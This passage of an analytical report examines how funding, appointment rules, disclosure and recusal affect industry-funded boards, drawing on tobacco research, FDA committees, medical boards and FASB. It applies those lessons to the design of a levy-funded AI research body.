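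Demands for open data are harder to satisfy. The institute promises access to the data behind its studies, except for personal information. Critics of the Six Cities study would say that this exception covers the data they most want to see. The institute has responded by letting independent analysts work on confidential records, which requires critics to trust whoever chooses the analysts.

### Which differences mattered

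| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle makers, with others for some programmes |
| Who chose directors | The companies | The EPA and main industry sponsors, by agreement |
| Who chose studies | The advisory board for grants, lawyers for special projects | A research committee, with the board's approval |
| Who judged results | Mainly scientific journals | A separate review committee |
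| Publication | Generally free under grants, restricted under some contracts | All results |
| Access to data | No comparable commitment | As far as confidentiality allows |

Both bodies had able scientists judging proposals, so the power to appoint directors explains more of the difference in their behavior than the use of an expert panel does. Directors chosen by the cigarette companies let company lawyers spend money in the council's name without asking its scientists. A board with no company members would have had little reason to risk its reputation by allowing this.

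Joint funding was probably the main reason the institute kept studying whether pollution was harmful. The EPA has to set limits on pollution, so it would soon have stopped paying for research that didn't address that question. The council had no funder who needed to know whether smoking was harmful.

Public funding also weakens industry's threat to leave, as long as the government doesn't insist on strict matching. Suppose each side pays $5 million and carmakers cut their part by $2 million. The budget falls to $8 million if the government keeps paying $5 million, but to $6 million if it only matches what industry gives, doubling the loss. In the year to June 2025, the EPA's grants fell while industry's contributions barely changed, so neither side seems to match the other dollar for dollar.

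Splitting the committees does more to build trust in results than to influence which subjects are studied. It helped the institute settle a dispute over two studies, but a second committee at the council would only have confirmed that the cell biology was sound. Publication rights mattered in cases like Homburger's, but they do not explain why the council generally avoided research on smoking, because most of its grantees were free to publish. The reanalysis required access to data, and such access also lets critics test any later study without a lawsuit.

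Cigarette companies also had more to lose than carmakers. Carmakers could fit cleaner engines and catalytic converters and pass much of the cost on to buyers, and their rivals had to do the same. Cigarette companies could not make a safe cigarette, and admitting that smoking killed people would have exposed them to ruinous lawsuits. Carmakers could therefore tolerate a body that might publish bad news. The cigarette companies would probably have refused to fund a body with the same rules in 1954.

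## What studies of members' ties have measured

The tobacco council and the Health Effects Institute differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much their directors' ties mattered. Statistical studies partly avoid this problem by comparing thousands of votes or dozens of boards. Most deal with medicine or accounting, and none measures how an industry-funded board divides its budget, so they provide only indirect evidence about spending.

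### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. Some of these experts have consulted for the drug's maker or own shares in it. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses a regression to compare the votes of members who had ties with those of members who had none. It covers 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

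The results are odds ratios. A member's odds of supporting the sponsor are the chance of a vote in its favour divided by the chance of a vote against. An odds ratio of 1.49 means that a member with ties has 1.49 times the odds of a member without ties. The third column below assumes that members without ties support the sponsor 60% of the time. The ranges in the last column are approximate, calculated from the published p-values.

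| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of supporting the sponsor | Approximate 95% range for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% | 1.6 to 15 |

Pham-Kanter concluded that members tied only to the sponsor favoured it, while members also tied to its competitors did not. But the difference between the two groups' estimates (1.49 and 1.16) could easily be due to chance, because their uncertainty ranges overlap so much. The effect of serving on an advisory board looks much larger, though its true size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

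Even if ties to competing companies cancel out when members vote on a drug, they may not on an industry-funded research board. A member paid by both a drug's sponsor and a rival has reasons to vote either way, because the rival may lose sales if the FDA approves the drug. But the companies that fund a research body may all dislike a study that could lead to restrictions on their products, and a member paid by several of them would then have more reason to oppose it.

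The study's main weakness is that companies choose their advisers. A company may hire an expert who already thinks well of its drug, in which case the payment did not cause the vote. This matters less to someone choosing a committee, because the member leans toward the sponsor either way.

Members with financial conflicts are seldom numerous enough to change the outcome of a committee vote. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* reports that typically about 13% of the members at a meeting have a reported conflict, or one or two people on a committee of twelve. If each is nine percentage points more likely to support the sponsor, together they add less than a fifth of a vote on average. An earlier study by Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, covered 221 meetings between 2001 and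 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, it found only a weak link between some types of conflict and voting, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes.

Other researchers have found no bias, or bias in the opposite direction. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared more than 5,700 votes from 316 meetings with the FDA's final decisions. Conflicted members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug. The comparison is a doubtful test of good judgment, because the FDA considers the committee's advice before it decides. The institute that published the report also had a Pfizer lawyer among its overseers. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the result depended on how a conflict was defined. Conflicted members were slightly more likely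 than others to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. A small bias among members tied only to the sponsor is plausible, but these studies do not firmly establish it.

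### Public members on medical boards

State medical boards in the United States license doctors and punish misconduct. Doctors hold most of the seats, so these boards are a useful test of whether outsiders make a profession discipline its own members more strictly. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) studied 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. It compared each board with itself over time so that lasting differences between states would not distort the results.

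| Change in the board | Estimated change in yearly disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors |
|---|---|
| Becomes independent of the rest of state government | 1.66 more |
| One more board member per 1,000 doctors | 1.14 more |
| One more full-time staff member per 1,000 doctors | 0.28 more |
| Larger share of members who are not doctors | No clear effect |
| Receives money from the state | No clear effect |

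The effect of independence is large, about 23.5% of the average rate. Independence here means that a board can discipline doctors without consulting another state department, not that the board is independent of doctors. The estimate comes entirely from boards that changed status during those years. When Law and Hansen separated the types of penalty, they found that independent boards restricted more licences but could not show that these boards removed more.

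The finding on public members is weaker than it sounds, because these non-doctors held between 10% and 30% of the seats on most boards and a majority on none. Law and Hansen suggest that a minority could still have had influence because, as they understood it, boards usually needed near-unanimity to act. But that requirement seems to limit a minority that wants more discipline. A few public members could have blocked a penalty, but to impose one they would have needed nearly all the doctors to agree.

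An older study by Dolan and Urban (1983), covering 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more non-doctors disciplined doctors more often. The two studies used different methods and measures of discipline. The first outsider on an all-doctor board may also have more effect than the third, and by 1993 only six of the boards had no outsiders. In the 1960s, medical boards disciplined only about 0.06% of doctors a year, so outsiders had more room to increase the rate.

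Later work has not settled the matter. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* lists non-doctor members, adequate staff and independence among the features associated with more severe discipline. Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, used Law and Hansen's data to study how boards respond to state legislatures. Earlier analyses cited in *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* found that boards disciplined less when their legislatures became more conservative. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors from 2021 to 2023, while Indiana's took 0.17. Its ranking does not show how much of that gap comes from who sits on the boards.

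The result on state money comes closest to testing whether a regulator goes easier on the people who fund it. Boards without state money, which are funded mainly by doctors' licence fees, disciplined doctors about as often as boards with it. But doctors must pay those fees to practise, so the comparison cannot show what happens when funders are free to stop paying.

Public members can also have ties to the industry through other organisations. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of the two representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review.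 The true shares are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not identify any.

The study did not examine how these representatives voted. Many patients want new drugs whether or not a company supports their group, so a vote for approval would not show that the money had influenced it. But a rule covering only personal payments would miss many of the ties the study counted. A charity's representative on an AI board could have the same kind of indirect tie if developers supported the charity.

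### Accounting standard-setters' careers

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for American companies' accounts. Its members give up their previous jobs when they join, so those jobs can only influence them afterwards through what they learned there or whom they know. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, looked for this influence in 149 draft rules from 1973 to 2007. They recorded the careers and political donations of all 39 FASB members in that period, and the backgrounds of the 41 commissioners of the SEC, which oversees FASB.

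Allen and Ramanna rated the drafts on reliability and relevance, two qualities that accountants value but that sometimes conflict. A figure is reliable if others can check it and relevant if it helps investors make decisions. The original price of a building is easy to verify, for example, but an estimate of its current sale price may be more useful. The researchers based their ratings on 908 letters in which the largest audit firms had commented on the drafts.

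Boards with more members from investment banking or investment management proposed rules that the auditors considered less reliable and more relevant. When the share of such members rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), reliability fell by about 74% of its average score and relevance rose by about 73% of its own. This was partly because these boards more often proposed valuing assets at current market prices. Allen and Ramanna found no similar effect for former auditors, who made up about 40% of the board on average.

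Auditors have their own reasons to dislike estimates, since a wrong one can get them sued. To check whether this affected the results, two research assistants who did not know the study's purpose rated 126 of the same drafts. The link with finance careers still held with their ratings, and also when Allen and Ramanna removed each FASB member from the data in turn.

It is harder to separate the effect of members' backgrounds from other changes over the same period. FASB had almost no members from finance until the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they made up just under 30%, or two of its seven members. Finance was growing throughout the economy in those years, and market-price accounting might have spread without them. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that the same pressures could have changed both the rules and the choice of members. All 149 drafts in the study came from one board, whose membership changed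 in one main way.

The study is still the best evidence here that a member's past career can matter after their former employer has stopped paying them. It also shows why "industry" can be too broad a label, since bankers and auditors both worked with company accounts, but their backgrounds were associated with the rules in different ways. At an AI body, a former safety researcher and a former sales executive from the same developer might well want different budgets.

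### Which subjects industry money favours

Studies of research agendas come closest to measuring spending priorities, because they examine which questions get funded. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles from a range of fields, found by searching three databases up to September 2017. In 19 of them, industry tended to favour research on things that companies could sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Other articles drew on internal company documents or interviews with researchers.

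This was a scoping review, which surveys the research on a subject without combining the results into one estimate, so it does not show how far industry money shifts a budget. Companies may also fund product research because nobody else will, while governments fund the rest. The mix of research would then differ by funder even if overall spending was sensible. This becomes a problem when industry supplies most of the money in a field, or when public funders do not pay for the research that companies leave out.

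*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. It used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. Company safety papers concentrated on testing and on alignment, which is work to make models behave as intended. Universities paid far more attention to bias.

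Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once a product is in use. They divided each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The universities published more than twice as many papers, so the two groups are easier to compare by rates than by counts.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
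|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Companies published on misinformation and medicine at less than half the universities' rate, but on model errors at twice their rate. That fits the pattern Fabbri and colleagues described, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. On several other subjects the two groups hardly differed. Together, these subjects made up only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, so universities also published little on most of them. Neither group published a paper on users becoming addicted to a model or forming a relationship with it.

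Strauss and colleagues searched by keyword, which misses papers that use other words, and they did not collect papers from Meta's website. Their data end in March 2025, a long time ago in AI. More seriously, they could count only what companies published. A company might study misinformation closely and keep the results private, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back research for competitive reasons. They attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, but did not test either explanation. Someone who thinks loss of control over AI is the greatest danger would regard the companies' interest in alignment as good judgment.

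The study shows what research each company chose to do with its own money and staff, and then to publish. A board funded by a levy would face different incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own chatbot may be helping people who want to sue it, and it takes that risk alone. If a common fund paid for a study of every company's chatbots, no company would be singled out for having investigated the harm. Industry members might then be more willing to approve the study, or they might unite against it because it threatened them all. Independent members and a supervisor could also change the result. The papers therefore suggest which subjects a levy-funded board should check for neglect, but they don't show whether the board would neglect them.

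To fill these gaps, a board would also need the companies' records. Strauss and colleagues argue that outside researchers lack data on how people actually use deployed models. They propose giving approved researchers limited access and the companies some protection from liability.

### Does disclosure work?

In experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, disclosure made biased advice worse. Volunteers who had seen a jar of coins only briefly guessed its value with help from advisers who had looked at it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high, and the guesses were less accurate when these advisers had to disclose that incentive than when they did not disclose it.

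Board members meet for years and can ask staff to check a colleague's claims, so they have more reason to protect their reputations than volunteers who exchange a few notes with a stranger. Later experiments suggest that such conditions matter. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure helped when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good before an appointment than after it, if candidates can give up the tie.

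Members of the public may speak at FDA committee meetings, and about a quarter of the speakers in the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed disclosed a financial tie. The odds of testifying in favour of the drug were between 3.0 and 6.1 times as high for speakers with ties as for other speakers. Disclosure did not make them neutral, but it may have helped the committee weigh what they said. Drug companies pay some patients' travel costs and presumably choose patients who already liked the drug, so the money may not have changed anyone's opinion.

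Pham-Kanter's results raise a similar doubt about whether disclosure prevents bias among voting members. The study relied on ties that members had declared to the FDA, so any bias it detected was present despite disclosure. It could not show whether the bias would have been larger if members had not disclosed their ties.

### Recusal and exclusion

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) counted how often the FDA kept members away from meetings because of their interests. For 17 meetings of its opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025, the agency issued 496 invitations and recorded 15 recusals, or about 3%. Cancer specialists were recused more often, with 57 recusals from 673 invitations. These figures don't measure what recusal achieves. GAO also found that the FDA had not published final guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, more than 13 years after a law required it.

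The FDA can also grant a waiver that lets a member with a conflict of interest take part because the committee needs their knowledge. In January 2025 it gave one to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competitors of the company under review. The direction of any bias is hard to guess in this case, since the stock might have given the member a reason to vote against the drug.

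Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007, tightened the limit each year and removed it in 2012. Cooper and Golec used the change to study what happens when a rule shuts out most conflicted experts. The average expertise of committee members fell sharply. Votes for approval went up, the opposite of what critics of industry influence had expected. One possible reason is that less experienced members missed problems in the data. But the study compared votes before and after a law, and the drugs under review and the FDA's own practices may have changed in the same years.

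An AI body would be at least as exposed as the FDA to a loss of expertise, because independent evaluators are scarce. The FDA's experience supports phasing in an exclusion rule and tracking its effect on members' knowledge. It gives less support for granting developers' employees votes, which the industry representatives on the FDA's opioid committees do not have. In April 2025 the agency said it would remove such representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed, and the effect on the committees' advice would be worth measuring.

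### Claims about seats that nobody seems to have tested

Much of the advice on designing an industry-funded board is about numbers of seats and how members are appointed. Little statistical evidence supports this advice, and some points seem to have none.

| Claim | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An independent majority would fund more research into harm | Law and Hansen on non-doctors | Boards with an outside majority, and any measure of spending |
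| Going from just under half the seats to just over half matters most | None | Boards that crossed the halfway point while little else changed |
| A veto over nominees lets payers weaken the independents | None | Law and Hansen left out methods of selection because these did not change |
| Members who cannot be reappointed are more independent | Allen and Ramanna on years served | A comparison of renewable and single terms |
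| A compulsory levy makes a board bolder than voluntary money does | Law and Hansen on state funding | Boards whose payers could leave |
| Recusal changes budgets | Lurie and colleagues on drug votes | Votes on budgets instead of single products |

The evidence on length of service is weak even for the bodies studied. Allen and Ramanna found that longer service at FASB and the SEC was associated with less reliable draft rules, but the association disappeared once they also accounted for political ties.

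Other countries offer some of the missing variety in board membership. *Organizational Professionalism* reports that members of the public hold half the seats on Britain's medical council, compared with about 24% in the United States and none in Iran. Medicine, courts and complaints procedures differ so much between these countries that simply comparing their discipline rates would reveal little. *Contours of the transatlantic regulatory landscape*, which compares British and Californian pharmacy regulators, leaves open whether their different designs lead to different outcomes.

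Sample size is probably the main obstacle. Suppose the share of the budget spent on research on harm typically varies by 10 percentage points between similar bodies, and an independent majority on the board raises it by 5. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16 × (10 ÷ 5)², or 64, bodies with such a majority and 64 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the majority raised the share by 10 points, 16 of each would be enough. The United States has only 22 farm checkoff programmes, and industry members run them all.

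Researchers would need fewer bodies if they followed the same ones before and after a change. They could also compare individual grants. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero sorted 121 studies of diet and obesity by topic and funder; 95% of the studies disclosed who had funded them. Researchers could do the same kind of analysis for an industry-funded board if it published its grants by topic, along with its members' votes.
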